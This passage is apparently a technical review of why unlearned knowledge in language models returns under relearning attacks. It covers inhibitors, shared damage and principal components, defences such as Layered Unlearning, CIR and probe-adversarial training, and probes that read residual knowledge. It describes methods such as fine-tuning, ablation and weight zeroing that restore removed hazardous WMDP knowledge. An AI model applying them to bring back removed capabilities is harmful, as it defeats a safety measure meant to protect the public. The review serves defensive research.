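In RTT, an attacker retrains a model on some forgotten facts and recovers others that can't be worked out from them. Psychologists described a similar effect in people who had learned the layout of a scrambled keyboard and partly forgotten it. When they relearned the positions of some letters, they also remembered the others better. *Distributed Representations Accelerate Evolution of Adaptive Behaviours* (Stone, 2007) calls this free-lunch learning and shows how it can arise in a network with only two weights.

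### A free lunch with two weights

Suppose a network multiplies each of its two inputs by a weight and adds the results. Its weights are (1, 1), and it stores two facts. The right answer is 1 for the input (1, 0) and 1.4 for the input (0.8, 0.6).

Forgetting now shifts the weights to (0, 0.5), so the network answers 0 for the first fact and 0.3 for the second. Retraining on the second fact alone changes each weight in proportion to its input until the answer is correct, which moves the weights to (0.88, 1.16). The network's answer for the first fact is now 0.88, close to the correct 1. Retraining on the second fact restored most of the first because both depend on the first weight.

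Relearning one fact doesn't always bring back another. If forgetting had moved the weights to (1, 0), the first fact would have survived, and relearning the second would have pushed the first fact's answer up to 1.48. Stone reports a proof that the probability of a benefit approaches 1 as the number of weights grows.

That proof assumes that forgetting adds random noise to the weights. *Falling towards Forgetfulness* (Stone and Jupp, 2008) proves that if the weights shrink towards zero instead, relearning some facts makes the others worse on average. Noise disturbs all the facts at once, and relearning some of them cancels part of it. Shrinking leaves no noise to cancel, so relearning only adds changes that suit the relearned facts and interfere with the rest. Both proofs concern simple linear networks with random facts, and real unlearning methods neither add random noise nor shrink every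 weight equally. But the proofs show that whether relearning some facts brings back others can depend on how the network forgot them.

For any network, a small training step on the facts in T changes the loss on the facts in V by about

−η (g_T · g_V)

where η is the learning rate and g_T and g_V are the gradients of the loss on each group. Training on T therefore helps V when the two gradients point in similar directions. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* compared such gradients for the forgotten TOFU authors. The questions about other authors' names, which had brought the forgotten names back, gave a gradient much closer to that of the test questions than differently worded questions about the same authors did.

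This doesn't explain why training on independent facts would move the weights in the same direction. Perhaps a single mechanism hides all of the facts, or unlearning damaged something they share, or almost any further training moves the weights back to their values before unlearning.

### One mechanism that hides every fact

*Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (Qian, Suriyakumar et al., 2025) suggests that unlearning gives the model an inhibitor, a mechanism that blocks answers whenever the prompt resembles the forget set. One inhibitor for the whole forget set is enough to meet the training objective. Retraining on a few of the facts would then remove the inhibitor, so the model could answer questions about the others again.

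Gradient ascent seems to produce something like this. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers put a question about forgotten material next to one about retained material, and the unlearned model could answer neither. So the model still detected the forgotten material, and detecting it was enough to block the answer to an unrelated question.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* found that unlearning mostly suppressed the stock wording of the answers. The ratio of the average loss on that wording to the average loss on the names rose steadily during unlearning. All the answers share the wording, so training on any of them can restore it for the others.

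Qian and colleagues tested their hypothesis by trying to build several inhibitors instead of one. Their method, Layered Unlearning, splits the forget set at random into groups, such as A, B and C, and runs an existing unlearning method in stages:

1. Forget A, while training the model to keep B and C.
2. Forget A and B, while training it to keep C.
3. Forget A, B and C.

Every stage also uses the ordinary retain set. For k groups F₁ to F_k and a retain set R, stage i computes

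θ_i = U(θ_{i−1}, F₁ ∪ … ∪ F_i, R ∪ F_{i+1} ∪ … ∪ F_k)

where U is the unlearning method, θ is the weights, the second argument lists what to forget and the third what to keep.

The first stage has to create an inhibitor for A alone, because the model must still answer questions about B and C. The second stage may then add an inhibitor that covers A and B, and the third stage may add one that covers all three groups. If so, retraining on C removes only the last inhibitor, and A and B stay hidden. Retraining on B removes the last two, which brings back C but not A. Retraining on A removes all three inhibitors and brings back everything. The hypothesis thus predicts that retraining on one group also brings back the groups unlearned after it, but not those unlearned before it.

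Qian and colleagues first tried this on a classifier with 145 weights that sorts points on a plane. Retraining on group B raised accuracy on group A to 93% after ordinary unlearning of both groups, but to only 30% after Layered Unlearning. Layered Unlearning didn't help in the other direction, where retraining on A restored accuracy on B to 96%. The classifier's weights are easy to plot. In one arrangement, where B surrounded A, the plot showed that the first stage lowered the weights around A and raised those around B.

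In a tiny transformer, by contrast, the barrier worked in both directions. The model learned which of three letters tends to follow which with 91% accuracy, and unlearning reduced this to about 33%. Retraining on one group then raised accuracy on the other to 76–78% after ordinary unlearning, but only to 51–53% after Layered Unlearning. When Qian and colleagues moved only the layered model's attention weights into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became almost as resistant as the layered one. Attention is the part of a transformer that brings in information from earlier tokens, so one would expect to find a mechanism that reacts to context there.

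They then applied the method to Zephyr-7B and WMDP, using RMU for unlearning. The table shows accuracy on one group after retraining on another. The attacker trained either on multiple-choice questions or on plain text about the same material.

| Retrained on | Tested on | RMU, questions | Layered RMU, questions | RMU, plain text | Layered RMU, plain text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | A | 41% | 31% | 48% | 44% |
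| C | A | 43% | 26% | 50% | 36% |
| C | B | 39% | 34% | 44% | 42% |
| A | B | 41% | 40% | 45% | 49% |
| A | C | 45% | 50% | 49% | 54% |
| B | C | 46% | 50% | 48% | 54% |

When the attacker had multiple-choice questions from a later group, the layers lowered the average recovered accuracy from 41% to 30%. When the questions came from an earlier group, the layers didn't help, and in two of the three cases the layered model recovered more accuracy. The hypothesis predicts this pattern.

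Plain text weakened the barrier, cutting the layered version's advantage over ordinary RMU from about 11 points to about 7. With plain text, the three protected cases averaged 47% for ordinary RMU and 41% for the layered version. Qian and colleagues suggest that plain text realigns the model's internal representations more directly. If an inhibitor reacts partly to the format of a question, that would also explain some of the difference.

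With SimNPO, a simpler relative of NPO, the layers reduced recovery in all six cases, whichever group the attacker had. The hypothesis can accommodate this, because a later stage may create an inhibitor for only the new group instead of one that covers every group so far. But it doesn't predict which of the two a given method will produce, so a one-way barrier and a two-way barrier are both consistent with it. Nobody has yet located the inhibitors inside the language models, and Qian and colleagues infer them from which facts return after retraining.

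The method works as a defence only if the attacker has no facts from the first group. RTT retrains on a random 80% of the forgotten facts, which would nearly always include some from every group. If the hypothesis is right, this would remove every inhibitor. Adding more groups doesn't solve this and makes training harder, because the model must learn to tell each pair of groups apart. The experiments also allowed models to lose up to 10% of their accuracy on the retain set.

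### Damage to what facts have in common

The inhibitor hypothesis assumes that the knowledge is intact behind a block. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) reports a result that a uniform block does not easily explain. It measured how strongly each fact was connected to other facts in the model. Before unlearning, well-connected facts were easier to recall, with average correlations between 0.39 and 0.51. After gradient ascent with a penalty for changing other behaviour, they tended to be harder to recall than less connected facts. The correlation became negative in all eight combinations of model and subject, with averages from −0.14 to −0.25.

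A block that hides every fact equally would push the correlation towards zero, not reverse it. To explain the reversal, the study proposes that well-connected facts share more of their weights with other facts in the forget set, so gradient ascent changes those weights repeatedly. Repairing the shared weights would then help an attacker recover many facts at once.

Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, show how such damage happens. Suppose a developer wants a model to forget that the capital of France is Paris. Training can make "Paris" less likely by weakening that fact, but also by weakening the model's idea of a capital or its habit of following "is" with an answer. Sondej and Yang compared the weight update for this fact with the updates for other facts in a small Llama model. The update for "The capital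 of Spain is Madrid" was 84% similar, compared with 7% to 10% for facts about what salt or diamonds contain.

A numerical example shows why. Let the activation for the question about France be (10, 3, 1) and the one for Spain (10, −1, 3). The first entry stands for what the questions have in common, and the other two for the countries. When training changes a layer's weights using one activation, the effect on another input is proportional to the dot product of the two:

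France on France: 10 × 10 + 3 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 110

France on Spain: 10 × 10 − 3 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 100

Forgetting Paris therefore damages Madrid 91% as much as it damages Paris. Likewise, when an attacker retrains the model on Madrid, Paris recovers 91% as much as Madrid does.

If the developer removes the first entry from the France activation before computing the update, the two products become 10 and 0. The update no longer affects Spain, so retraining on Spain has far less to repair. The update also has a weaker effect on France, so the developer has to make it 11 times as large to get the same amount of forgetting.

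This is the idea behind CIR. For each of the model's MLP blocks, the parts of a layer in which many researchers think a transformer stores facts, the method does the following:

1. It runs the forget text through the model and records the activations that enter the block and the gradients that come back to it.
2. It finds the average of each and the directions along which each varies most.
3. It removes the average and those directions from the activations and gradients.
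4. It computes the weight update from what is left.

Sondej and Yang removed 24 directions from the activations and 36 from the gradients, and found that anything between 12 and 48 worked about as well. They combined CIR with a loss they call MLP breaking, which pushes each block's output on forget text away from its original direction.

Sondej and Yang also looked at 50 unlearning runs to see how much forgetting survived an attack like RTT. The attack never raised accuracy above its level at the point during unlearning when the loss on the retain set first rose by 0.1%. Forgetting before that point lasted, but the attack could usually reverse what came later. They suggest this is why Deeb and Roger, who allowed 5% damage, recovered nearly everything. Sondej and Yang found the 0.1% threshold by trial and error, so it may not hold for other models. The pattern does fit the idea that attacks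 mainly repair collateral damage.

### Recovery along dominant components

Xiao and colleagues measured the damage and its repair directly. They collected the activations of Llama-3.1-8B on the forget set and split them into principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. A few components accounted for most of the variance, and many minor ones accounted for the rest.

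For each component, they compared the activations before unlearning (h₀), after unlearning (h_u) and after RTT (h_r):

recovery = (h_r − h_u) ÷ (h₀ − h_u)

with each difference measured along that component. A value of 1 means that the attack completely reversed the change, and 0 means that it reversed none of it. Gradient ascent had changed mainly the dominant components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of the change along them. It reversed much less along the minor ones. NPO and RMU gave the same pattern.

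Xiao and colleagues derive a formula for this:

recovery ≈ 1 − exp(−c · s · T)

Here s is the variance along a component, c is a constant, and T is the number of training steps (not the set of facts in RTT). For a dominant component with c · s = 0.5, five steps give 1 − exp(−2.5), or 92%. For a minor component with a hundredth of that variance, c · s is 0.005, and five steps give 1 − exp(−0.025), or 2.5%.

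The formula alone offers little protection, because the minor component also reaches 92% after 500 steps, which an attacker can easily afford. Xiao and colleagues therefore add a second argument. The changes that different texts call for along a dominant component mostly agree, so they add up over a batch. Along a minor component they differ from text to text and tend to cancel out. If ρ is the share of the variance that texts on the same subject have in common and B is the batch size, the ratio of signal to noise is about

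√(B · ρ ÷ (1 − ρ))

In a batch of 16 texts, the ratio is 12 when ρ is 0.9 and only 0.4 when ρ is 0.01. Retraining on some facts would then never reliably restore what is specific to the others.

Both arguments depend on the model staying close enough to its starting point for a linear approximation to hold, and on the attacker's text varying along the same dominant components as the forget set. The second assumption is safe for RTT, where the attacker's text and the forget set come from the same collection of facts, but less safe for an attack that uses unrelated text.

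### Does avoiding the dominant components help?

If this explanation is right, unlearning should last longer when it changes only the minor components. Minor-component unlearning (MCU), the idea behind Xiao and colleagues' RMU-MCU, tries to do this by leaving the dominant components out of the unlearning loss. CIR filters the weight updates instead, so a developer can use the two together. The table gives accuracy on the cybersecurity questions from WMDP, where the original model scored 57.6%.

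| Method | After unlearning | After RTT |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| RMU with MCU | 28.8% | 53.9% |
| RMU with CIR | 28.0% | 50.5% |
| RMU with CIR and MCU | 31.7% | 43.3% |
| MLP breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| MLP breaking with MCU | 26.0% | 52.0% |
| MLP breaking with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% |
| MLP breaking with CIR and SAM | 26.2% | 28.5% |

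MCU on its own barely helped RMU, lowering accuracy after the attack from 54.6% to 53.9%. It helped more when CIR filtered the updates, and most of the improvement for MLP breaking came from CIR. On the Years dataset, MCU alone helped RMU more, lowering its score after the attack from 64.3% to 54.9%, but CIR alone lowered it to 37.4%.

When combined with CIR and MLP breaking, sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) did better than MCU on the cybersecurity questions but worse on biology and on Years.

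Xiao and colleagues often report the gap between the scores before and after the attack, which can be misleading. MLP breaking with CIR starts at 20.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing, and rises to 37.2%. That 17.0-point gap is three times the 5.7-point gap for the version with MCU, but part of it is only a return to chance. The final accuracies, 37.2% and 31.6%, are a better comparison, and they differ by 5.6 points. When Xiao and colleagues chose copies of the two models that both started near 24%, the final scores were 38.9% and 32.6%, so MCU's advantage was still about 6 points.

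Even that six-point advantage amounts to only two or three questions, because the cybersecurity set has 203 questions and RTT keeps a fifth of them, about 41, for the final test. But MCU also lowered the final score on biology and Years, and on two other models, Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B.

A control experiment gives the best evidence that the dominant components themselves matter. Xiao and colleagues removed either the next 32 components or 32 random directions instead of the top 32. The final score was 31.6% with the top 32 removed, compared with 36.9% for the next 32 and 37.6% for the random directions, which are both about the same as without MCU.

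The results for CIR fit this explanation less well. CIR made MLP breaking far more resistant to relearning, yet its changes to the activations were still mostly along the dominant components. If changes there are always easy to reverse, CIR should not have worked so well. Xiao and colleagues answer that CIR puts its changes in parts of the weights that relearning alters slowly. That is plausible, but it means that to predict how well a method will resist relearning, we need to know which weights produced the change as well as the principal components of the activations.

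### Chance or a path back to the old weights?

Shared damage explains why retraining on a fact about one capital city helps bring back facts about others. It is less obvious why training on unrelated material would help. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) considers two possibilities. Unlearning may leave the weights so close to their old values that almost any small change can restore the facts by chance, or training on other material may systematically reverse the changes that unlearning made.

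Researchers studied this in two-layer networks, which are small enough for a person to read the weights. Each network learned a formula such as "(a and b and c and d) or (e and f and g and h)" and had to output yes if all the variables in at least one bracket were true. Some neurons detected particular brackets, and others suppressed false alarms. Each bracket stood for a fact, so the researchers could erase one and look for its traces in the weights.

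They compared three methods: gradient ascent, task vectors and distillation. The task vector method trains a copy of the network further on the target bracket, then subtracts the resulting weight change from the original weights. For distillation, they trained a new network from random weights to copy the old one, using only data about the other brackets. They counted a bracket as recovered when the network again recognised at least 80% of its examples, and stopped after 60 epochs.

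| Method | Training data | Median time to recover | Networks that did not recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Erased bracket | 7 epochs | 0% |
| Gradient ascent | Other brackets only | 37 epochs | 54% |
| Task vector | Erased bracket | 10 epochs | 0% |
| Task vector | Other brackets only | 14 epochs | 17% |
| Distillation | Erased bracket | 17 epochs | 0% |
| Distillation | Other brackets only | – | 100% |

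In these networks, training on the other brackets often revived the erased one even though no variable appeared in more than one bracket. The brackets did still share neurons. When brackets also shared variables, the proportion of networks that failed to recover fell from 54% to 17% for gradient ascent and from 17% to zero for the task vector method. Overlap between facts therefore makes recovery easier, as the shared-damage explanation predicts.

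Gradient ascent and the task vector method hardly changed the direction of the weights. The cosine distance between the old and new weights was at most 0.017, where 0 means the same direction and 1 means a right angle. For the distilled networks, the distance was about 1, so there was no small change to reverse. Those networks failed to recover the erased bracket even when the training data covered every bracket.

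To separate chance from reversal, Kodama and colleagues compared two changes in the weights that link a neuron to the variables in a bracket. One is d₀, the change between the original and the erased network, and the other is d_f, the change that later training made. They then calculated how much of d_f lay along the same line as d₀:

parallel fraction = length of the part of d_f along d₀ ÷ length of d_f

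A random change would give a fraction of about 0.3 to 0.4 on average, because these vectors have only four to eight entries. After the task vector method, training on other brackets gave fractions between 0.96 and 1.00. Gradient ascent gave similar values for the erased bracket and somewhat lower ones for some of the others. Kodama and colleagues conclude that recovery moves the weights back toward their old values rather than in a random direction.

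The measurement is weaker evidence for this than it seems. The fraction ignores direction along the line, so moving the weights further from their old values counts as much as moving them back. If erasing a bracket lowers four weights by 1 each, later training that raises them all by 0.5 has a parallel fraction of 1, and so does training that lowers them all by another 0.5. The variables in a bracket are also interchangeable, so any training that treats them alike will move their weights up or down together. Erasure probably did the same, which would make the fraction high whatever the cause.

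The recoveries show that the weights often moved in the right direction. But 54% of the networks erased with gradient ascent didn't recover from training on other brackets, so movement along this line was either too slow or didn't always lead back. A signed version of the measurement, reported separately for the networks that recovered and those that didn't, would show which.

### Where the explanations conflict

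These explanations can all be partly true of the same model. An inhibitor is a change to the weights that may well lie along a dominant component, and removing it moves the weights back toward their values before unlearning. However, the explanations lead to different predictions in some cases.

An inhibitor that reacts only to forget text should survive training on unrelated text such as school maths problems, which never trigger it, so training on them shouldn't remove it. But Doshi and Stickland almost completely restored RMU models by training them on unrelated data. Qian and colleagues say that their work doesn't address attacks of this kind. A general pull towards the old weights would explain the recovery, but then training on gibberish should work too, and in Hu and colleagues' experiment it left accuracy at 25%. Damage to shared components fits both results if all ordinary text uses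 those components and gibberish doesn't, but nobody has measured whether this is true.

The one-way barrier in Layered Unlearning supports the inhibitor hypothesis. In the gradient formula, g_T · g_V is the same whichever group the attacker trains on, so overlap between two groups should at first help recovery equally in both directions. This was roughly true of ordinary RMU, which scored 45% on C after retraining on A and 43% on A after retraining on C. The layered version scored 50% on C but only 26% on A. The formula holds only for a single small step, so a longer attack could produce a lopsided result for some other reason, but the inhibitor hypothesis predicted which way the difference would go.

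Having weights close to the old ones doesn't seem to be enough for a model to recover. CIR barely disturbs the rest of the model, so the weights probably stay close, yet much of the forgetting survives RTT. Training may pull the weights back only in directions that the training data uses, which would make the results from CIR and the small networks easier to reconcile. Gradient ascent leaves most of its changes in those directions, while CIR avoids them.

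None of the explanations easily accounts for Random Birthdays, the dataset on which GradDiff seems to have really erased the facts. Its questions all have the same form, so a shared inhibitor should have been easy to learn, and damage to what the questions have in common should have been easy to repair. Deeb and Roger's suggestion that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than pretraining may explain this result. If so, what an attacker can bring back also depends on how the model originally learned the facts.

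## What do probes show about knowledge that remains?

A linear probe is a simple classifier that an evaluator trains to find the answer in a model's activations. Unlike a relearning attack, it doesn't change the model. Jang and colleagues trained probes on every layer of an RMU version of Zephyr-7B and retrieved no meaningful information about hazardous biology. Yet directional ablation or a little fine-tuning restores most of an RMU model's lost accuracy.

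### How to train a probe

*Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (2025) describes the usual procedure. Researchers run many inputs through a model, save the activation vector at one layer and one position in the text, and fit a linear formula that predicts a label from the vector. For a yes-or-no label, a common choice is

p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the activation, w and b are the numbers that the probe learns, and σ turns the result into a probability. Such a simple formula can't do much work of its own, so if it finds the answer, the model had probably already computed it.

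*Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024) tests for hazardous knowledge by training a four-way probe on a model's output scores for half of the WMDP questions and testing it on the other half. The split is essential because a linear probe with more inputs than training questions can fit almost any labels perfectly, even random ones, so its accuracy on those questions is not evidence of remaining knowledge. A Zephyr activation, for example, has 4,096 entries, while half of the biology questions is only about 640. Choosing a layer also requires separate questions, since the best of 32 layers will score well partly by luck. *LUMOS* (2026) chooses the layer on one set of questions and reports the score on another.

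A probe can also do well on new items for the wrong reason. Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, looked for signs that a model had memorised well-known texts, such as the MIT software licence. They wrote a paraphrase of each text as a control. A probe that had to tell one licence from its paraphrase scored 100% on every model, because it could recognise the words. They therefore trained the probe on all but one of the texts and tested it on the remaining one.

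Even that wasn't enough, because the probe could also tell apart two paraphrases that the model had never memorised. In the middle layers of Mistral-7B it did so about 80% of the time. Rupa and Andy subtract this baseline:

gap = accuracy on memorised text against paraphrase − accuracy on paraphrase against paraphrase

In Pythia-70M, a very small language model, the average gap was 0.32. In an untrained copy with random weights, it was still 0.19. The two differed mainly in the deeper layers, where the random copy's gap disappeared.

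### Why the answer can be missing from every layer

A probe tests only what the model computes on a given prompt, and the weights may be able to compute much more.

Suppose that when someone asks for the capital of France, a model's early layers write "France" into the residual stream and layer 12 turns it into "Paris". If RMU drowns out "France" with its fixed vector at layer 7, layer 12 no longer gets a usable input. It never writes "Paris", so a probe won't find it at any layer. But layer 12's weights haven't changed, so the lookup works again if an attacker removes the vector.

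The vector alone wouldn't hide an answer from a trained probe, which can learn to ignore a pattern that is the same in every activation. A low score therefore suggests that the later layers didn't compute the answer, which fits the example.

In 2025, Dang and colleagues applied several attacks to an RMU model. One was the logit lens, which passes the activations of earlier layers through the model's own final output step. It scored 28.6% on the cybersecurity questions, the same as the RMU model's ordinary answers. Setting selected weights to zero raised accuracy to 40.6%, close to the original model's 44.3%. This involved no training, so the remaining weights still held the knowledge.

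In a 2026 paper, Dang and colleagues found the same disagreement between probing and fine-tuning in the RMU variant that adds a fixed vector to the original activations. The logit lens recovered little of the forgotten knowledge at any layer, but fine-tuning on a few texts from the forget set, or closely related ones, fully restored it. Training on unrelated text did not restore it.

### Reading whole answers from each layer

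A multiple-choice probe only has to pick one of four letters, so the activations might still contain the answer in a form that the probe misses. *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, a September 2026 study, looks for whole written answers instead.

The researchers train a separate decoder for each layer of each unlearned model. Each decoder starts as a copy of the model's final layer and, like that layer, turns an activation into a score for every possible next token. The researchers train it on 80% of the questions and answers in the forget set, leave the rest of the model unchanged, and test it on the other 20%.

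One test question is about the year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. The right answer is 2005. A model unlearned with NPO answered 2004, but the decoder at layer 28 of the same model produced 2005. The decoder also recovered the year from models unlearned with SimNPO and with NPO plus sharpness-aware minimization (SAM).

| Forget set | Model | Unlearning methods | What the decoders recovered |
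|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU (invented authors) | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | NPO, SimNPO, RMU | More correct answers than the model's own output, for almost every method |
| MUSE (BBC news) | Llama 2 7B | GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO, SURE, NPO with SAM | Article text at several layers, and better answers than the output in the final layers, for every method |
| WMDP biology | Zephyr-7B | GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO, RMU | Substantial content for every method, including three whose own output scored near zero |

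RMU did unusually badly on WMDP, where the decoders recovered more from it than from NPO or SimNPO. It looked like the best of the three on multiple-choice accuracy, which was 31.2%, compared with 42.5% for NPO and 41.6% for SimNPO. The decoder result complicates the explanation that the lookup never runs, because at least some of the relevant content seems to have reached the activations.

The study concludes that unlearning silences the output while the hidden states stay readable. It supports this with a theorem about the final layer. Suppose that moving an activation in some direction raises every token's score by the same amount. If Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne have scores of 5, 2 and 1, adding 4 to each gives 9, 6 and 5, and softmax turns both sets into the same probabilities. A fact stored along that direction would be invisible in the output but easy for a probe to find. The theorem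 proves that, at most,

information in the output ≤ ε² · Var(μ)

where μ is how far the fact moves the activation along the direction, and ε is how unevenly that movement changes the scores. When ε is zero, the output reveals nothing, however much the activation contains. This shows that a model could hide a fact in this way, but not that unlearning methods do so.

The unlearned models' output also showed more remaining knowledge than the conclusion implies. On TOFU, the original model scored only 26.7 on a test of whether its answers implied the correct ones, and the unlearned models still scored between 15.6 and 22.4. On questions about the news, scores fell from 63.7 to between 38.7 and 53.4. Models unlearned with NPO, SURE (a method designed to survive rounding) or NPO with SAM almost entirely stopped reciting the articles, but those unlearned with GradDiff or SimNPO did not.

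A bigger problem is that the decoders are powerful. One for Llama 2 7B has about 131 million weights, compared with roughly 16,000 in a four-way linear probe on the same activations. The decoders also train on answers from the forget set, 320 of them for TOFU. Those answers share patterns, for example in the names and birthplaces of TOFU's fictional authors, so a decoder could learn to guess well even if the model contained none of this information. Such guessing could easily raise the average score, though it is hard to explain the stag party answer this way. The study compares the unlearned models with the original but not with one that wasn't trained on the forget set, so it is unclear how much of the recovered content came from the decoders' own training.

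### Image classifiers and the missing baseline

Retraining a small image classifier without the forget data takes little compute, so researchers can measure the retrained model directly as a baseline. In two studies from 2026, researchers made classifiers forget whole categories of pictures. They then froze each network, trained a new linear layer on all the categories, including the forgotten ones, and measured how well it recognised pictures from those.

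*Erased, but Not Gone* used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and removed the airplanes. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (Gao, Unal and colleagues, 2026) used the same photographs and also removed 20 of the 200 categories in Tiny ImageNet. The table gives the probes' accuracy on forgotten categories. Each row is a published unlearning method, except for the original and retrained models.

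| Model | *Erased, but Not Gone*, CIFAR-10 | Gao and colleagues, CIFAR-10, one category | Gao and colleagues, Tiny ImageNet, 20 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 94% | 66% |
| Retrained without the category | 45% | 77% | 30% |
| SCRUB | 46% | 75% | 57% |
| UNSIR | 54% | 85% | 61% |
| NegGrad+ | – | 67% | 55% |
| Random labels | – | 92% | 58% |
| SSD | 70% | – | – |
| Amnesiac | 75% | – | – |
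| POUR-P | 83% | – | – |

The retrained models were never trained on images labelled as airplanes, and without a probe they never classified an image as one. Yet the probes recognised 45% of the airplanes in one study and 77% of the forgotten pictures in the other. Features that a network learns from birds, ships and trucks are evidently useful for recognising airplanes too. In one of Gao and colleagues' tests, on a dataset with 100 categories, the probe scored higher on the retrained network (85%) than on the original (75%).

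A probe accuracy of 70% doesn't by itself show that a model has retained knowledge. It is evidence of retention in the first study, where the baseline is 45%, but would not be in the second, where the baseline is 77%. The two studies trained their networks differently, so one study's baseline can't be used for the other.

Most of the unlearned models scored well above their own baseline, especially on Tiny ImageNet. Gao and colleagues trace this to the last layer. In a well-trained classifier, the weights for a category point in the same direction as the average features of its pictures. Suppose airplanes have average features (2, 1) and the weights for "airplane" are also (2, 1), which gives a score of 5. Unlearning can reverse the weights to (−1.6, −0.8). The score drops to −4, so the classifier no longer answers "airplane", but the features are still (2, 1), and a new linear layer can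 use them to recognize airplanes.

SCRUB trains a model to copy its old answers on everything except the forgotten data. When it changed only the last layer, accuracy fell to zero on the forgotten category and was 93.1% on the others. When it changed the whole network, accuracy on the forgotten category also fell to zero, but was 91.4% on the others. Testing only the outputs wouldn't distinguish the two models, even though changing only the last layer leaves every feature intact.

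Gao and colleagues fix the last layer's weights to the average features, so that the classifier can only forget a category by changing its features. Combined with UNSIR, this remedy cut the probe's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85% to 31%, with little harm to the other categories. Their table shows exceptions to their claim that the remedy consistently beats the retrained model on this measure. When the remedy was combined with random labels, the probe still scored 86%, and the classifier itself still recognised 81% of the pictures it was meant to forget.

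SCRUB's probe scores on CIFAR-10 nearly match those of the retrained model, at 46% against 45% in one study and 75% against 77% in the other. *Erased, but Not Gone* measured how similar the networks' internal representations were, on a scale from 0 to 1. On airplane pictures, two retrained models had an average similarity of 0.80. SCRUB's similarity to them was 0.52, lower than that of the original model before unlearning (0.58). The close probe scores therefore did not show that SCRUB had produced the same kind of network as retraining.

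The same study then retrained several of the networks on five airplane pictures and counted the epochs until they recognised at least 90% of airplanes.

| Model | Probe accuracy on airplanes | Epochs to relearn | Accuracy on other categories afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 45% | 44–48 (7 of 10 models) | 36–58% |
| SCRUB | 46% | 4–5 | 0% |
| SSD | 70% | 25–35 | 79–83% |
| POUR-D | 70% | 15–16 (2 of 3 runs) | 77–78% |
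| Amnesiac | 75% | Not reached in 3 runs | – |

Probe accuracy did not predict relearning speed across the methods in this test. SSD and POUR-D fit the expected pattern, with probe scores above the baseline and faster relearning, but one took about twice as long as the other despite having the same probe score. Amnesiac had the highest probe score and never relearned within the limit. SCRUB relearned about ten times faster than the retrained models, but it no longer recognised anything else, so it was probably labelling every picture an airplane.

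### Training a model against probes

If knowledge that a probe can read from a model's activations helps an attacker, making it unreadable to probes should slow relearning. Some methods try to do this by training the model and a probe against each other.

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* introduces one such method, Probe-Adversarial Representation Suppression (PARS). It minimises

L_forget + α · L_retain − β · L_probe

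where L_forget is the NPO loss, L_retain protects other knowledge, and L_probe is the average loss of the best decoders at several layers. The minus sign rewards the model for making the decoders fail. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* does something similar for toxic language. Its method, REPO, trains a small classifier to tell from each token's activation whether the text is toxic, and trains the language model to fool it. A second loss keeps the model's predictions on harmless text close to the original ones.

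Both studies ran relearning attacks and included NPO for comparison. The attack on PARS was 75 steps of training on a small part of the forget set, and the attack on REPO was fine-tuning on ten toxic examples. Each cell shows the score after unlearning, followed by the score after the attack.

| Test | Original score | Method trained against probes | Share of the gap recovered | NPO | Share of the gap recovered |
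|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles, recited text | 56.3 | PARS: 0.9 → 26.8 | 47% | 0.3 → 41.5 | 74% |
| News articles, questions | 63.7 | PARS: 40.1 → 45.3 | 22% | 41.3 → 50.1 | 39% |
| TOFU questions | 26.7 | PARS: 13.0 → 20.4 | 54% | 18.6 → 20.4 | 22% |
| Toxicity, GPT-2 Medium, familiar prompts | 0.281 | REPO: 0.116 → 0.169 | 32% | 0.143 → 0.202 | 43% |
| Toxicity, GPT-2 Medium, new prompts | 0.513 | REPO: 0.206 → 0.294 | 29% | 0.230 → 0.377 | 52% |

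Training against probes made the attack less effective in four of the five tests. On TOFU, PARS started with a lower score than NPO but ended with the same one. The PARS study overstates the improvement. It reports that, compared with NPO plus SAM, PARS lowered the scores after relearning by 61% for recited text and 19% for questions, but its own table gives reductions of 35% and 10%.

These attacks were also short, and in every test the models regained a good part of what they had lost. REPO's results concern a tendency to write toxic text, which may be stored quite differently from a fact. Still, RMU also changes internal representations, and GPT-2 Medium regained more of its lost toxicity after RMU (58% on familiar prompts and 67% on new ones) than after REPO. Disturbing activations in general seems to help less than removing what a classifier can find in them.

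Rupa and Andy's method, probe-geometry alignment (PGA), is more economical. At each layer it finds the direction w that the probe uses and penalises only the difference between memorised text and its paraphrase along that direction:

penalty = average of (w · [h(memorised) − h(paraphrase)])²

The rest of the activation need not change. On Pythia-70M, PGA made the memorised texts much less likely and did little damage to other text. For the same loss of general ability, it suppressed recall 6.6 times as much as the best version of a penalty on the whole activation. But Rupa and Andy report relearning results only for other edits, made to a tiny network with one memorised secret, which returned after one to three training steps. It is unknown whether PGA slows relearning.

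### What success and failure establish

When a probe succeeds on held-out items and clearly beats the same probe on a never-trained model, the unlearned model's activations still carry a trace of the forgotten data. The trace may be less than the knowledge itself, because activations can distinguish a familiar text even when the model can't recite it. In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) trained probes to detect whether a text belonged to the forget set, and found that these still worked on TOFU and MUSE after every major unlearning method they tested.

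To estimate how much of this information is left over from before unlearning, they split it into two parts:

I(Y; U) = I_shared + I_new

I_shared is the information about Y, whether a text was in the forget set, that is present in both the unlearned model's activation, U, and the original model's activation. Researchers estimate it by training one probe on each model and requiring the two probes to make the same predictions. Models with more shared information were more vulnerable to known attacks, which suggests that probes measure something an attacker can use. The estimate is a lower bound, because a better probe might find more.

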